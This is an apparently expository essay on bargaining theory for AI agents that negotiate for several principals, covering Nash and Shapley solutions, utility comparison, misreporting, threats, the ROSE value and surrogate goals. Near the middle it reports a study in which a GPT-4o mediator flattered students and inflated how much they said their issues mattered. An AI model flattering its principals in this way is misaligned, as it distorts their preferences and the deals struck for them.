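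If Bob is risk-averse but every plan has a certain payoff, the firms should still choose plan C, because they could replace any deal under another plan with a plan C deal that gives both of them more dollars. Bob's risk aversion changes only the split. If he has square-root utility, the Nash rule gives Alice $16 and Bob $8.

The choice of plan can change when the payoffs are uncertain. Suppose plan C gives Bob $48 or nothing, depending on a coin toss. The average is still $24, but Bob values this gamble the same as a certain $12, so plan B now looks better. If Alice values money linearly, she can take on the risk by collecting any $48 payoff and paying Bob a fixed sum either way. Plan C is then worth $24 again. Kalai and Kalai expect parties with different attitudes to risk to include such trades in their deals. To make these trades, an agent needs authority to promise payments that depend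 on later events, which is broader than permission to pay a fixed price.

### Promises and reported values

The parties also need a way to ensure that promised payments are made. Vendor 2 makes $80 at the airport instead of $100 at the beach, so it loses $20 on any day when vendor 1 keeps the $160 it promised. If vendor 1 pays in the morning, vendor 2 can take the money and go to the beach anyway. To prevent both problems, a third party could hold the payment until evening. Vendor 1 also has a reason to pay if the two vendors deal with each other repeatedly. Refusing to pay saves it $160 once, but it forgoes $140 for each later day without cooperation, so it loses overall if cooperation stops for two days. Two software agents that may never deal with each other again have no such reason to pay.

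Even with reliable payments, an agent can gain by misstating what a plan is worth. Suppose Bob's agent reports the values of plans B and C as $11 and $20, each $4 too low. Plan C still has the highest total, but Bob pays Alice only $10, half the reported $20, and keeps $14 of the true $24. Alice's agent has the same incentive to understate her gains.

Kalai and Kalai discuss a manufacturer who privately knows the cost of an item and a distributor who privately knows what it will sell for. According to a theorem by Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, no negotiating procedure can generally guarantee that they trade whenever the sale would be profitable. Kalai and Kalai avoid this difficulty by assuming that the real costs and revenues come to light later, so that payments can depend on them. That assumption is reasonable for the profits of a joint venture, which accountants can check, but not for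 how much someone enjoys owning a painting.

Sometimes the parties can replace a disputed number with a test. In another of Kalai and Kalai's examples, two professional wrestlers will compete for $1,000 and share an extra $500 if they put on a good show. A good show requires choreography, so they have to agree in advance on who wins. If they bargained as the vendors did, each wrestler's share would depend on the chance of winning a real fight, and they might never agree on that chance. Instead, they can hold a real match in private, agree that its winner gets $1,250 of the $1,500 and its loser $250, and then perform the choreographed match in public. On average, each wrestler receives exactly the coco value, whatever either of them believed beforehand.

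### Exchange rates without payments

When real payments are impossible, game theorists can still use imaginary ones to find a solution. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, Shapley (1967) accepts an outcome only if, under some scaling of the parties' utilities, it is both equitable and efficient, meaning that the scaled utilities have the largest possible total.

1. Choose an exchange rate between Alice's utility and Bob's.
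2. Pretend that they can make payments at that rate. Find the largest total and divide the gain equally.
3. Check whether they can reach that result without any payment. If they can't, try another rate.

In the dollar version of the three-option example, the largest total at a rate of one to one is 24, and the equal split is 12 each. Alice and Bob can't reach that split without payments, so the rate fails. If each of Bob's dollars counts as 40 cents, the totals become 10 for plan A, 12 for plan B and 9.6 for plan C. Plan B has the largest total, and it gives Alice 6 and Bob 15 × 0.4 = 6. No imaginary payment is needed, so plan B is the solution.

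Plan B is also the Nash solution, and the two always coincide in two-party bargaining. *An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value* (Aumann, 1983) compares the rates to market prices, which adjust until demand matches supply.

The rate also shows how much a payment limit matters. When Bob's agent can pay nothing, the rate is 40 cents. With the $4 limit, it is about 67 cents, because 13 × 2/3 = 8.67. Once Bob's agent can pay $12, the rate is a dollar, because the parties can make real payments at that rate.

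With three or more parties, an equal split may be unfair because some parties contribute more than others. Shapley's earlier solution for games with payments, the Shapley value, accounts for this by treating the parties as joining one at a time. Each party receives the average amount its arrival adds to what the group can secure, taken over all possible orders. In the voting example, any two voters form a majority. The first two can secure 20 together, either of them can secure 15 with the third, and all three can secure 20. The Shapley value is 7.5 for each of the first two and 5 for the third, so the first proposal passes and its two supporters each pay the third voter 2.5.

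The third voter gets something because the first two each have an alternative partner. But the first two could also exclude the third and keep 10 each. Kaneko and Wooders show that for every division of the 20, some pair can do better by itself. The Shapley value is therefore easier to defend as an arbitrator's decision than as a prediction of what three separate agents would agree on.

Shapley's solution for games without payments uses exchange rates to calculate what each subgroup could secure, then finds the Shapley value. The result counts as a solution only if the whole group can reach it without payments. John Harsanyi's 1963 solution also uses exchange rates, but it specifies what the members of every subgroup would receive if only they cooperated. Hart (1985), in *An Axiomatization of Harsanyi's Nontransferable Utility Solution*, shows that the axioms for Harsanyi's solution look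 formally identical to Aumann's for Shapley's. Both solutions reduce to Nash's when two parties bargain and to the Shapley value when payments are free, but they can differ when three or more parties bargain and payments are not free.

Models of negotiation haven't settled which solution to use, because different procedures lead to different solutions. *Bargaining and Value* describes a procedure for any number of parties that leads to Nash's solution and the Shapley value in the same special cases, but in general it leads to a third solution, by Michael Maschler and Guillermo Owen. In *Decentralized multilateral bargaining*, Ju and Vidal-Puga constructed a procedure with counteroffers and partial agreements that leads to Shapley's solution instead.

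The exchange rates are also open to dispute. *Non Symmetric Cardinal Value Allocations* gives an example in which the method can assign two identical participants different rates, and therefore different results. It concludes that the rates may not be meaningful comparisons of utility. If an agent shared by several firms used this method, two firms in the same position could receive different deals, and the agent could not give the one that did worse a reason for the difference.

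## Can one principal's gain be compared with another's?

Shapley's method derives its exchange rates from the bargain itself, so a shared agent can't use them to determine whether Alice or Bob has more at stake. Only some bargaining rules need that information. We can identify them by changing the units of one side's utility and checking whether the deal changes.

Suppose we measure Bob's utility in units one third the size. Plan B is then worth 15 to him and plan C 24, but he would make the same choices as before, even between lotteries. The table gives each rule's result for Alice and Bob, converted back to the original units.

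| Rule | Bob's original units | Units one third the size |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 6 and 5 (plan B) | 0 and 8 (plan C) |
| Egalitarian | 5.33 and 5.33 | 7.89 and 2.63 |
| Nash | 6 and 5 | 6 and 5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.10 and 4.88 | 6.10 and 4.88 |

Tripling Bob's numbers changes the outcome under both rules, even though nothing about Bob has changed. He gets his favorite plan under the sum, because each of his gains counts for more. The egalitarian rule cuts his utility in half, because he seems to need less to match Alice's gain.

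An agent that uses the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky rule doesn't need to know how Alice's units relate to Bob's, and neither side can gain by multiplying all its numbers. This works only because the rules ignore how much one side cares compared with the other. Suppose two colleagues share an assistant that schedules their only meeting. One slot would make Alice miss a medical treatment, and the other would make Bob miss lunch. Each considers the bad slot no better than having no meeting. If we set each person's good slot at 1 and bad slot at 0, the problem is symmetric, so under either rule the assistant tosses a fair coin. Most people would want it to choose the slot that lets Alice get her treatment.

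Many economists think that comparing one person's utility with another's is meaningless. Binmore's *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (2009) quotes the early utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, who likened adding up different people's happiness to adding 20 apples to 20 pears. But Binmore agrees with Harsanyi that rational ethics would have little content if nobody could compare utilities.

### Rescaling everyone by the same formula

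One way to create a common scale is normalization, which rescales utilities so that some statistic is the same for everyone. Range normalization, or the zero–one rule, assigns 0 to each person's worst outcome and 1 to their best. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* (1995) that if preferences have a top and a bottom, this is the only right way to compare how well they are satisfied. He also thought that everyday comparisons of well-being are probably not comparisons of preference satisfaction. The meeting example supports this second point, because the zero–one rule makes the treatment and the lunch equally important.

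MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, dispute that the zero–one rule is the only option. They quote the economist Amartya Sen's objection that other scales are just as symmetric, such as setting each person's worst option at 0 and making the utilities of all the options add up to 1. They tentatively recommend equalizing the variance, a measure of how widely a person's utilities are spread around their average. Their main argument is that this gives everyone an equal say. Most of the paper is about comparing moral theories, but the mathematics is the same for people.

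The choice of statistic can decide the outcome. Suppose Alice and Bob must choose one of ten suppliers. Alice likes only one of them, Bob likes five others equally, and neither likes the remaining four. Range normalization gives Alice's supplier and each of Bob's a total of 1, so they tie. Variance normalization divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, 0.3 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob, so Alice's supplier wins by 3.3 to 2. If Bob's five suppliers are branches of one company and the list includes that company only once, variance normalization also produces a tie, so its scale depends on how the options are listed.

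A shared agent could normalize separately for each decision, or once for all the decisions it might face. MacAskill and colleagues show that the first approach leads to cyclical choices. With only two options, normalizing gives every principal's preference the same strength, so the agent is just counting votes. Suppose three principals rank three options X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y. The agent chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, by two votes to one each time. Normalizing once avoids the cycle, but the principals must first agree on how likely each decision is.

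### Compromises that one side should refuse

Treutlein argues against using normalization to choose a compromise, because it can leave a party worse off than no compromise would. In his example, player 1 can do player 2 a favor that lowers player 1's utility by 1 and raises player 2's by 3. Player 2's only choice is whether to take an action that lowers player 1's utility by 3 and player 2's own by 1. Without a compromise, neither player acts and both get 0.

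The two players' utilities have the same variance over the four possible outcomes, so variance normalization leaves their relative scale unchanged. Player 2 cannot return the favor, so no deal could benefit both players, and player 1 should refuse. But maximizing the normalized sum selects the outcome where player 1 does the favor, which gives player 1 a utility of −1 and player 2 a utility of 3.

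Treutlein suspects that similar problems affect every method that doesn't pick a point on the Pareto frontier directly. He recommends using a bargaining rule to choose the point.

He also proves that when agents act separately, they generally need to maximize the same weighted sum to avoid waste. His earlier example, in which Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5, shows why. Suppose Alice's agent gives both sides' utilities equal weight, while Bob's agent counts each unit of his utility as three of hers. Alice's agent then spends 0.5 units on Bob's aims and Bob's agent spends 4.5 on them, which gives Alice a utility of 10 and Bob a utility of 4. If each agent spent 2.5 units on Bob's aims, Alice would still have 10 and Bob would have about 4.47. Two developers who choose sensible but different normalizations can therefore build agents that together waste resources.

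### Willingness to pay

Money gives another common scale. In the token example from *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, each token is worth a billion times as much money to Bob as to Alice. Without payments, a scale-invariant rule treats this Bob the same as a Bob who merely reports bigger numbers. Payments reveal the difference, because Bob can offer Alice $5 million for a token and she will accept. The post concludes that we can compare utilities.

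One commenter objected that utility is private and can't be compared between people. The author answered that a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, can reveal what people are willing to pay. Bidding less than the item is worth to a bidder can't lower the price they pay if they win, and bidding more only adds cases where they win at a loss, so honest bids are best.

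The auction reveals how much money each bidder would give up, but a dollar may do one bidder more good than another. The author acknowledges that bids work only if everyone has enough money to express their preferences. Suppose everyone's utility is the logarithm of their wealth, and owning a machine adds *v*. Someone with wealth *W* would pay at most

*W*(1 − *e*^(−*v*)).

If Alice has $10,000 and the machine adds 0.1 to her utility, she would pay up to $952. If Bob has $1 million and the machine adds only 0.01 to his, he would pay up to $9,950. Willingness to pay therefore favors the rich, since Bob would pay about ten times as much as Alice even though the machine does him a tenth as much good on this scale.

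Giving everyone the same budget of artificial tokens would remove the advantage of wealth. But it would also treat everyone's preferences as equally important overall, so it is another kind of normalization. Alice could show that the treatment matters more than lunch only by saving tokens she would otherwise spend on other decisions.

### An outside judge

An arbitrator can use facts that preferences and prices leave out. An arbitrator who knows what the two appointments are can judge that the treatment matters more, without asking either colleague about lotteries.

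The comparison often doesn't have to be precise. In the three-option example, suppose one unit of Bob's utility counts as *k* units of Alice's. Plan A then scores 10, plan B scores 6 + 5*k*, and plan C scores 8*k*. Plan B scores highest for any *k* between 0.8 and 2, so judges who disagree by a factor of two could still recommend the same plan. Under the egalitarian rule, however, any change in *k* changes the lottery.

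The harder problem is who has the authority to make the comparison. The commenter who called utility private and incomparable also pointed out that no outside controller can make agents agree on a fair deal or on the deal with the largest total utility. A company can appoint a judge for its own departments, but two firms have to agree on one, and each will favor a judge likely to give its interests more weight. If the shared agent acts as the judge, its developer's view of whose needs are serious affects the deal.

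### What principals gain by lying

Any rule that depends on reported utilities gives the principals some reason to lie. Under the equal-weight sum, a principal can lie simply by scaling up their utilities. If Bob triples his, he gets plan C. Alice can then multiply hers by 10 and get plan A, and nothing stops either from going further.

The Nash rule removes this incentive but still rewards a principal for seeming less averse to risk. Suppose Alice and Bob divide $100 and neither can earn anything elsewhere. If each may report either a linear or a square-root utility function, Bob receives the following amounts.

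| | Alice reports linear | Alice reports square-root |
|---|---|---|
| Bob reports linear | $50 | $67 |
| Bob reports square-root | $33 | $50 |

Alice and Bob each do better by reporting linear utility, whatever the other does. Kıbrıs works through the same game with his tariff example. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has the same weakness in a milder form. Under that rule, Bob gets $38 if he reports square-root utility and Alice reports linear utility.

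Crawford and Varian (1979) proved the general result in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*. If everyone knows that both sides want more of a single divisible good, and neither may claim to enjoy risk, each side's best report is linear utility, so both report it and divide the good equally. Lying wastes nothing here because every division of the money is efficient. It even helps a risk-averse Bob, who would have received only $33 if he had been honest. But a shared agent that believed Bob's report might later take risks with his money that he would hate.

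Lying can leave both sides worse off when the best compromise is a single plan. In the three-option example, plan B is the Nash solution as long as each side likes it at least as much as a coin toss between that side's favorite plan and no deal. Bob is actually indifferent between plan B and a 62.5% chance of plan C. Suppose he claims that a 41% chance of C would be just as good as B. If Alice is honest, the Nash rule now picks plan C with 15% probability and plan B otherwise, and Bob's true expected utility rises from 5 to about 5.46. Alice can likewise claim that a 38% chance of plan A is as good to her as B, when the true figure is 60%. If both lie, plan B appears worse for both sides than a coin toss between A and C, so the agent tosses the coin. Alice's expected utility is then 5 and Bob's is 4, compared with 6 and 5 if both had been honest.

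Crawford and Varian's result also depends on forbidding principals to claim that they enjoy risk. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, sees no reason why a principal willing to lie would respect that limit. Without it, there are many equilibria, and reporting first can be an advantage. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $100, Alice values money linearly, and Bob has square-root utility. Alice commits first, reporting that she reaches half her maximum utility only at $75. The Nash rule always gives each side at least half of the maximum utility it reports, so Bob can't get more than $25 from any report that leads to a deal. In Gómez's game, incompatible reports lead to a coin toss for the whole $100, which Bob values exactly as much as $25, so he gains nothing by holding out. If Bob commits first, he can get $50.

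With several goods, principals can also lie about which goods they prefer. Sobel (1981) studied this case in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*. According to Kıbrıs's summary, for many bargaining rules, the equilibria in which both sides report linear utilities lead to roughly what a market would produce if each side started with half of everything and then traded. So lying need not lead to a bad deal. However, Gómez notes that Sobel also found equilibria with other kinds of reports, and nobody had described all of them.

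Better formulas won't remove the problem entirely. The post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states that any normalization method that always reaches a Pareto-optimal outcome is vulnerable to lying, unless it makes one party a dictator. It counts the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules among these methods.

### Utilities that an agent has to guess

Most principals will give their agent a few sentences of instructions rather than a utility function, and the agent will have to infer the rest of their preferences.

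Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, measured how well a language model can estimate people's preferences. They asked 38 students to prepare for a dispute between roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to a system built on GPT-4o and 18 to a professional mediator, for 8 to 10 minutes each. The students also rated their own preferences on five-point scales. The system's estimates had a typical error of 0.61, about 15% of the range, compared with 0.95 for the mediators' estimates.

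An error of that size may not matter much. If an agent underestimated Bob's utility for plan B by 15% of his range, the Nash rule would add only about a 5% chance of plan C. An agent could also avoid guessing by asking each principal to choose between plan B and a coin toss between their favorite plan and no deal. If both choose B, the agent has found the Nash solution without knowing either utility function. But importance ratings are not utilities, because a student who rates quiet hours 5 and guests 3 hasn't said which gambles between them they would accept.

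The conversation can also change what the agent is trying to measure. GPT-4o was more flattering than the mediators, with affirming content in 36.6% of its messages compared with 18.9% of theirs. On average, students who talked to it rated the issues 0.20 points more important afterwards, while those who talked to a mediator rated them 0.36 points less important. This is weak evidence because there were so few students, but if the effect is real, an encouraging agent would inflate its principal's stakes without anyone intending to lie. In a second study, revised instructions reduced the share of affirming messages to 16.8%.

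Short instructions also leave out how issues interact. Robu and Klein (2025), in *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes*, point out that most automated negotiators value each issue separately and add up the values. In one example, a buyer values one item at 7 and another at 5 but would pay only 7 for both, because one largely replaces the other. An agent that asked about the items separately would value the pair at 12. With 50 yes-or-no issues there are about 10¹⁵ possible packages, so nobody can state a value for each. Robu and Klein simplify the search by dividing the issues into clusters with few links between them, but the agent still has to learn which issues interact.

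Some principals don't have consistent preferences. Someone who chooses as in the Allais paradox will seem more or less averse to risk depending on which lotteries the agent asks about. Under the Nash rule, the agent's choice of questions could therefore change that person's share of the money.

### Asking only which way to move

A mediator could avoid using utility numbers. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) studies a mediator that knows only the direction in which each side would most like to change the current proposal. The mediator can estimate that direction by suggesting small changes and asking the side whether each is better, worse or the same.

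A mediator that knows only which direction each side wants to move provably cannot always find the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. For example, suppose two sides choose a position *x* between 0 and 1. Side 1 wants 0 and has a cost of *x*². Side 2 wants 1 and has a cost of (*x* − 1)². Failing to agree costs each side 1. Both solutions are then *x* = 0.5. If side 1's cost is *x*⁴ instead, the Nash solution is about 0.60 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is about 0.62. The mediator can't tell the two cases apart, because in both of them side 1 always wants to move toward 0 and side 2 toward 1.

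Gupta and colleagues treat such a change as a possible exaggeration or modeling error, so they want a method that ignores it. But it can also be a real difference in attitude to risk. A mediator that asks only about guaranteed outcomes learns nothing about attitudes to risk or about who cares more.

One method moves the proposal in steps. At each step, each side pulls the proposal toward its ideal with a strength equal to the distance between the two. If the pulls were always equal, they would cancel out and the proposal would stay where it started. Because they depend on distance, a proposal that starts at 0.2 moves toward the middle, for example to 0.35, then 0.425, then 0.4625.

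Kıbrıs recounts Shapley's proof that when two parties have infinitely many possible deals, a rule that depends only on how each party ranks them must either make one party a dictator or always choose disagreement. This doesn't rule out Gupta and colleagues' mediator, because the proof covers rules that use only the set of possible utilities. The mediator also uses the terms of the deal and measures distances between them.

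The comparison problem then returns in the choice of units. If a contract covers price and delivery time, measuring delivery in hours instead of days changes the distances and can change the result. Principals can also still gain by lying. If side 1's ideal is really 0.3 and side 2's is 1, the method settles at 0.65, but side 1 can pull the result to 0.5 by claiming that its ideal is 0. The method also needs terms that can vary gradually, so it can't choose among plans A, B and C as they stand.

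In one experiment, ten simulated investors shared a portfolio of up to 50 stocks, and the mediator asked each investor between 1 and 10,000 questions at every step. Asking more questions brought the result closer to the one that exact directions would have given. Even with far fewer questions than stocks, the result was typically better than the starting portfolio. No person would answer 10,000 questions per step, but a language model could answer on a principal's behalf, though its answers would be only as accurate as its estimate of what the principal wanted. The proof that the method always converges covers only costs that are smooth and strongly convex, meaning they curve upward by at least some minimum amount everywhere.

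The calculation also leaves out what the parties would get without a deal. In the example with *x* between 0 and 1, each side loses 0.25 at the midpoint. If side 2 would lose only 0.2 without a deal, it should reject the mediator's proposal.

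## What counts as no deal, and can threats change it?

So far, Alice and Bob have known what each would get without a deal. Suppose they divide $100 that both value linearly, and failing to agree would leave Alice with *a* dollars and Bob with *b*. The Nash rule then gives Bob

50 + (*b* − *a*)/2.

If Alice has no other offer but her agent believes that Bob has one worth $20, Bob gets $60 instead of $50. He gets another 50 cents for each extra dollar that her agent believes he could get elsewhere, even though he never takes the other offer.

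### Overstated outside offers

Bob can therefore gain by inventing an offer, and so can Alice. If Bob falsely claims $20, Alice does best by claiming $80, because the rule then gives her 50 + (80 − 20)/2 = $80. Each side does best by claiming whatever the other's claim leaves of the $100, and each then receives exactly what it claimed. The claims now act as demands, and any division of the money can result. If each claims $60, no division satisfies both and they lose the whole $100. Inventing an offer is therefore more dangerous than lying about attitudes to risk, which wasted none of the money in the same example.

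Alice's agent can ask for proof, such as a signed offer from the other customer. It should also ask whether Bob would really leave. Suppose the two sides make alternating offers, both are patient, and Bob may leave for $20 whenever he rejects a proposal. He expects about $50 if he stays, so he won't leave, and the outside offer doesn't affect the split. A $60 outside offer would change the split, because Alice would have to match it. The $20 matters only if something might end the talks against both sides' wishes and leave Bob with it. In that case he gets $60, the same amount as under the Nash rule.

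### Four candidates

An outside offer is a simple case, because Alice can't change what it is worth to Bob. But how one side fares without a deal often depends on what the other side then does. The following game is Treutlein's, with names added for the options. Alice's utility comes first.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob competes | Bob sabotages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
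| Alice competes | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

The simplest candidate for the disagreement point is the status quo, meaning what each side has now. It makes sense when nothing will change unless they agree, for example when two firms consider adding a project to their existing business. It is misleading if their current contract expires next month, because then neither side can keep what it has now.

Another candidate is what each side would get by acting alone and ignoring the other. This suits parties whose actions don't interfere, such as two agents that each spend their own resources on their own aims. When actions do interfere, each side has to predict the other, so the natural candidate is the non-cooperative equilibrium, where each side's action is its best reply to the other's. In the table, competing is better for each side whatever the other does, so in equilibrium both compete and get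 3 each. The equilibrium is a sensible fallback if the game has only one. But with more than two parties, Treutlein shows that sometimes every deal that leaves no one worse off than the equilibrium gives some subgroup a reason to leave and cooperate by itself.

The last candidate is each side's guaranteed minimum, the most it can secure whatever the other does. Bob can secure 3 by competing, but Alice can secure only −3 because Bob might sabotage her. Nobody should accept less than their guaranteed minimum. But it is a poor basis for dividing gains, because Alice's minimum is calculated as if Bob would sabotage her, regardless of how much that would hurt him.

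These choices matter a lot under the Nash rule.

| Disagreement point | Without a deal | Nash deal |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |
| Guaranteed minimums | −3 and 3 | 2 and 5 |
| Threats chosen by both sides | −3 and 2 | 2.5 and 4.75 |

### Choosing a threat

The last row comes from Nash's (1953) model in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*. Each side first announces what it will do if the talks fail. Each then learns the other's threat and demands some amount of utility. If the demands are compatible, both sides get what they asked for. Otherwise, they carry out their threats.

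Like the false claims about outside offers, the demands can have many equilibria. Nash selected one by making it uncertain whether demands near the limit were compatible, then shrinking that uncertainty to zero. This selects the deal with the largest product of the players' gains over what they would get if the threats were carried out. *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) shows that the same solution holds under any penalty for incompatible demands, provided the penalty is the same for both players.

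In the table, Bob threatens sabotage and Alice threatens to compete. The Nash deal is then a lottery with a 25% chance that both cooperate and a 75% chance that Alice cooperates while Bob competes. Bob gains 0.75 over the deal based on the equilibrium from a threat he never carries out. Alice ends up with 2.5, less than the 3 she would get if neither side negotiated or made threats.

Bob's threat isn't believable by itself, because sabotage gives him 2 and competing gives him 3. To make it believable, he must bind himself to it in advance. Treutlein notes that people often can't do this, and that rational agents should arguably refuse to treat such a threat as the disagreement point even when it is binding. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each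 other repeatedly and can sign contracts. Software might also make threats easier to believe, if the other side can inspect an agent's code and confirm that it will carry them out.

Threats can be worth far more when the parties can pay each other. Suppose Bob decides what a jointly owned factory makes. Product X would earn Bob $50 and Alice nothing, while product Y would earn Alice $40 and Bob nothing. Under the cooperative-competitive value, the rule that set the hot-dog vendors' side payment, Bob makes X and keeps the $50.

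Now suppose Alice gets a way to do Bob $1,000 of damage at no cost to herself. If the talks fail, she gets 0 and he loses $950. A deal avoids the $1,000 of damage, and the rule divides that saving equally, so Bob pays Alice $500. If she could do $2,000 of damage, he would pay her $1,000. Two firms whose agents followed this rule would have a reason to spend money on ways to hurt each other.

Switching to another well-known bargaining rule doesn't avoid the effect of threats. Kalai and Kalai found that when two parties can pay each other and know each other's payoffs, all the major solutions in which the parties choose their threats give the same result.

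Some defenders of the rule argue that this isn't a problem because, if Alice cares about Bob, her utility function already counts harm to him as a loss, which weakens her threat. That may hold between friends, but a firm's agent may not care about a competitor.

### Fallbacks that both sides would carry out

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor (2022) traces the trouble to an axiom behind the cooperative-competitive value, which says that gaining an option can't hurt a player. Nash's theory of threats also uses a version of this axiom. The game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve, is a counterexample to it. If Alice's car was built without a steering wheel, Bob has to swerve. If she gains a steering wheel, he can insist that she sometimes swerve instead.

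Diffractor's first proposal is to use only fallbacks that each side would want to carry out if the talks failed, which rules out Bob's sabotage. The fallback would be a correlated equilibrium, in which each side follows a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and neither gains by disobeying it. Correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and any lottery between them is also a correlated equilibrium. In Treutlein's game, the only correlated equilibrium is for both sides to compete, so the Nash deal is 4 each.

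In most conflicts, the fallback is less clear. At a junction, "Alice always goes first" and "Bob always goes first" are also correlated equilibria. If Alice and Bob care only about going first, choosing the fallback settles the dispute. With three or more parties, it is also unclear what a subgroup could get on its own, because that depends on whether the others would cooperate with each other.

In the comments, one reader objected that an agent can choose any policy, including a harsh one for failed talks, so such threats aren't necessarily empty. The reader suggested that the disagreement point should be whatever happens when bargaining breaks down. Nobody observes the conflicts that a deal prevents, but a firm whose agents negotiate thousands of contracts could estimate the disagreement point from the talks that fail.

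### The ROSE value

A later proposal, the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value, has no separate threat stage. For two parties who can pay each other, calculating it takes four steps.

1. Imagine that a fair coin decides who moves first.
2. The first mover commits to an action, expecting the other side to reply with whatever suits it best. The first mover can pay the other side just enough to choose the reply with the highest total instead.
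3. The second mover proposes the plan with the highest total overall. It guarantees the first mover the amount from step 2 and keeps the rest.
4. Each side receives the average of its results from the two orders.

In the factory example, Bob gets $50 and Alice gets nothing, with or without her power to do $1,000 of damage. If she committed to using it, Bob would be $1,000 poorer whichever product he made. He would still choose X, so she would gain nothing. In general, if both sides acquire ways to destroy each other's utility without losing any of their own, their ROSE values stay the same however much they can destroy. Each side also gets at least its guaranteed minimum.

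Threats that depend on the other side's choice can still benefit the side that makes them. Suppose X earns Bob $50 and Y earns Alice $40, and Alice can do $60 of damage to Bob if he makes X but can't hurt him if he makes Y. If Alice moves first and commits to damaging X, making X would lose Bob $10, so he would rather make Y. He therefore offers to pay her $40 to leave X undamaged, and keeps $10. If Bob moves first, he commits to X, and Alice gains nothing by damaging it, so he keeps $50. If each is equally likely to move first, Alice gets $20 on average and Bob gets $30. Increasing the damage to $1,000 wouldn't raise Alice's average, because her gain is limited by what Y is worth to her.

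A rule that resists threats can also leave producers unpaid. Suppose Bob has baked a loaf of bread that he would otherwise throw away, and it is worth $5 to Alice. The cooperative-competitive value gives each of them $2.50. The ROSE value gives Alice the full $5, so a baker following this rule could never recover the cost of his flour. Alice could fix this by promising before he bakes to cover his costs. But the ROSE value treats refusing to hand over a loaf like threatening to destroy it. As Treutlein notes, whether something is extortion or fair trade depends on which outcome counts as the default.

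When the two sides can't pay each other, the ROSE rule uses an imaginary exchange rate, as Shapley's does, and the disagreement point only limits how much each side can ask for. Suppose Alice and Bob have $100 to divide and can't make other payments, and failing to agree would cost Alice $1,000 and Bob nothing. The Nash rule gives Bob the whole $100, while the ROSE rule gives each $50. If Alice would instead lose nothing and Bob has an outside offer of $20, Alice can't ask for more than $80, and both rules give Bob $60.

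One bargaining problem can have several ROSE solutions, though. The three-option example has three:

- a lottery with a 5/6 chance of plan B and a 1/6 chance of plan C, which gives Alice 5 and Bob 5.5
- plan B itself, which gives them 6 and 5
- a lottery with an 80% chance of plan B and a 20% chance of plan A, which gives them 6.8 and 4

All three solutions are at least as good for both sides as a coin toss between plans A and C, but the sides still disagree about which to use. They could bargain again, with a fallback that gives each side its worst result from this list, 5 for Alice and 4 for Bob. The three solutions would then be much closer together, with Alice getting between 5.9 and 6.2. Further rounds would narrow the range again, but nobody has proved that this works in general, and a stubborn party could refuse to settle at any round.

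The ROSE value also assumes that both sides know each other's payoffs. The cooperative-competitive value has a version for parties with private information, but the original proposal for ROSE left that problem open.

### Making conflict less costly

All these methods require the two sides to agree on what would happen without a deal. If each expects the other to back down, neither will accept a compromise. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for "safe Pareto improvements", changes that leave both sides at least as well off however the conflict would have turned out.

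In one example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each government lets a commission decide whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army or only a political leader. If only one country sends an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5. Sending an army is better for each country whatever the other does, so both send one.

The governments can do better if each instead tells its commission to leave the army at home but to treat a clash of demands as if it were a war.

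| Who demands the desert | Both armed | Neither armed | Neither armed, as the commissions score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| First country only | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Second country only | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands. If they clash, each country gets 1 instead of −3. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so they clash one time in 16 and each country gains 0.25 on average from the change. The governments don't need to know how often the commissions would clash, because neither country does worse in any row.

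The argument assumes that the commissions play two games with the same structure in the same way, and that removing an option doesn't change how they play if another option is better whatever the other side does. The governments must also make their instructions public and binding, and each must make its own conditional on the other's. Otherwise one of them could send an army against an unarmed neighbor.

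The assumption about similar games is the more doubtful one. A commission that knew a clash was now harmless, and didn't really care about its artificial score, might demand the desert more often. If only one commission did so, the other country could get 0 instead of 1 or 2.

### Surrogate goals in language models

An agent's developer can apply the same idea to threats. Suppose a competitor threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's firm unless the firm leaves a market. Bob can give his agent a surrogate goal of preventing the competitor from burning $100, which the agent values as much as preventing the advertisements. The competitor can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If Bob's agent refuses and the competitor carries out the threat, the competitor loses $100 and Bob loses nothing.

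Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested this on 101 scenarios by measuring whether a model gave in to threats to burn money as often as it had originally given in to the matching ordinary threats. A prompt explaining the goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples, gave the closest match. A close second was a three-step method in which one prompt detects a threat to burn money, another translates it into an ordinary threat, and a third asks the model, which isn't told about the translation, to respond.

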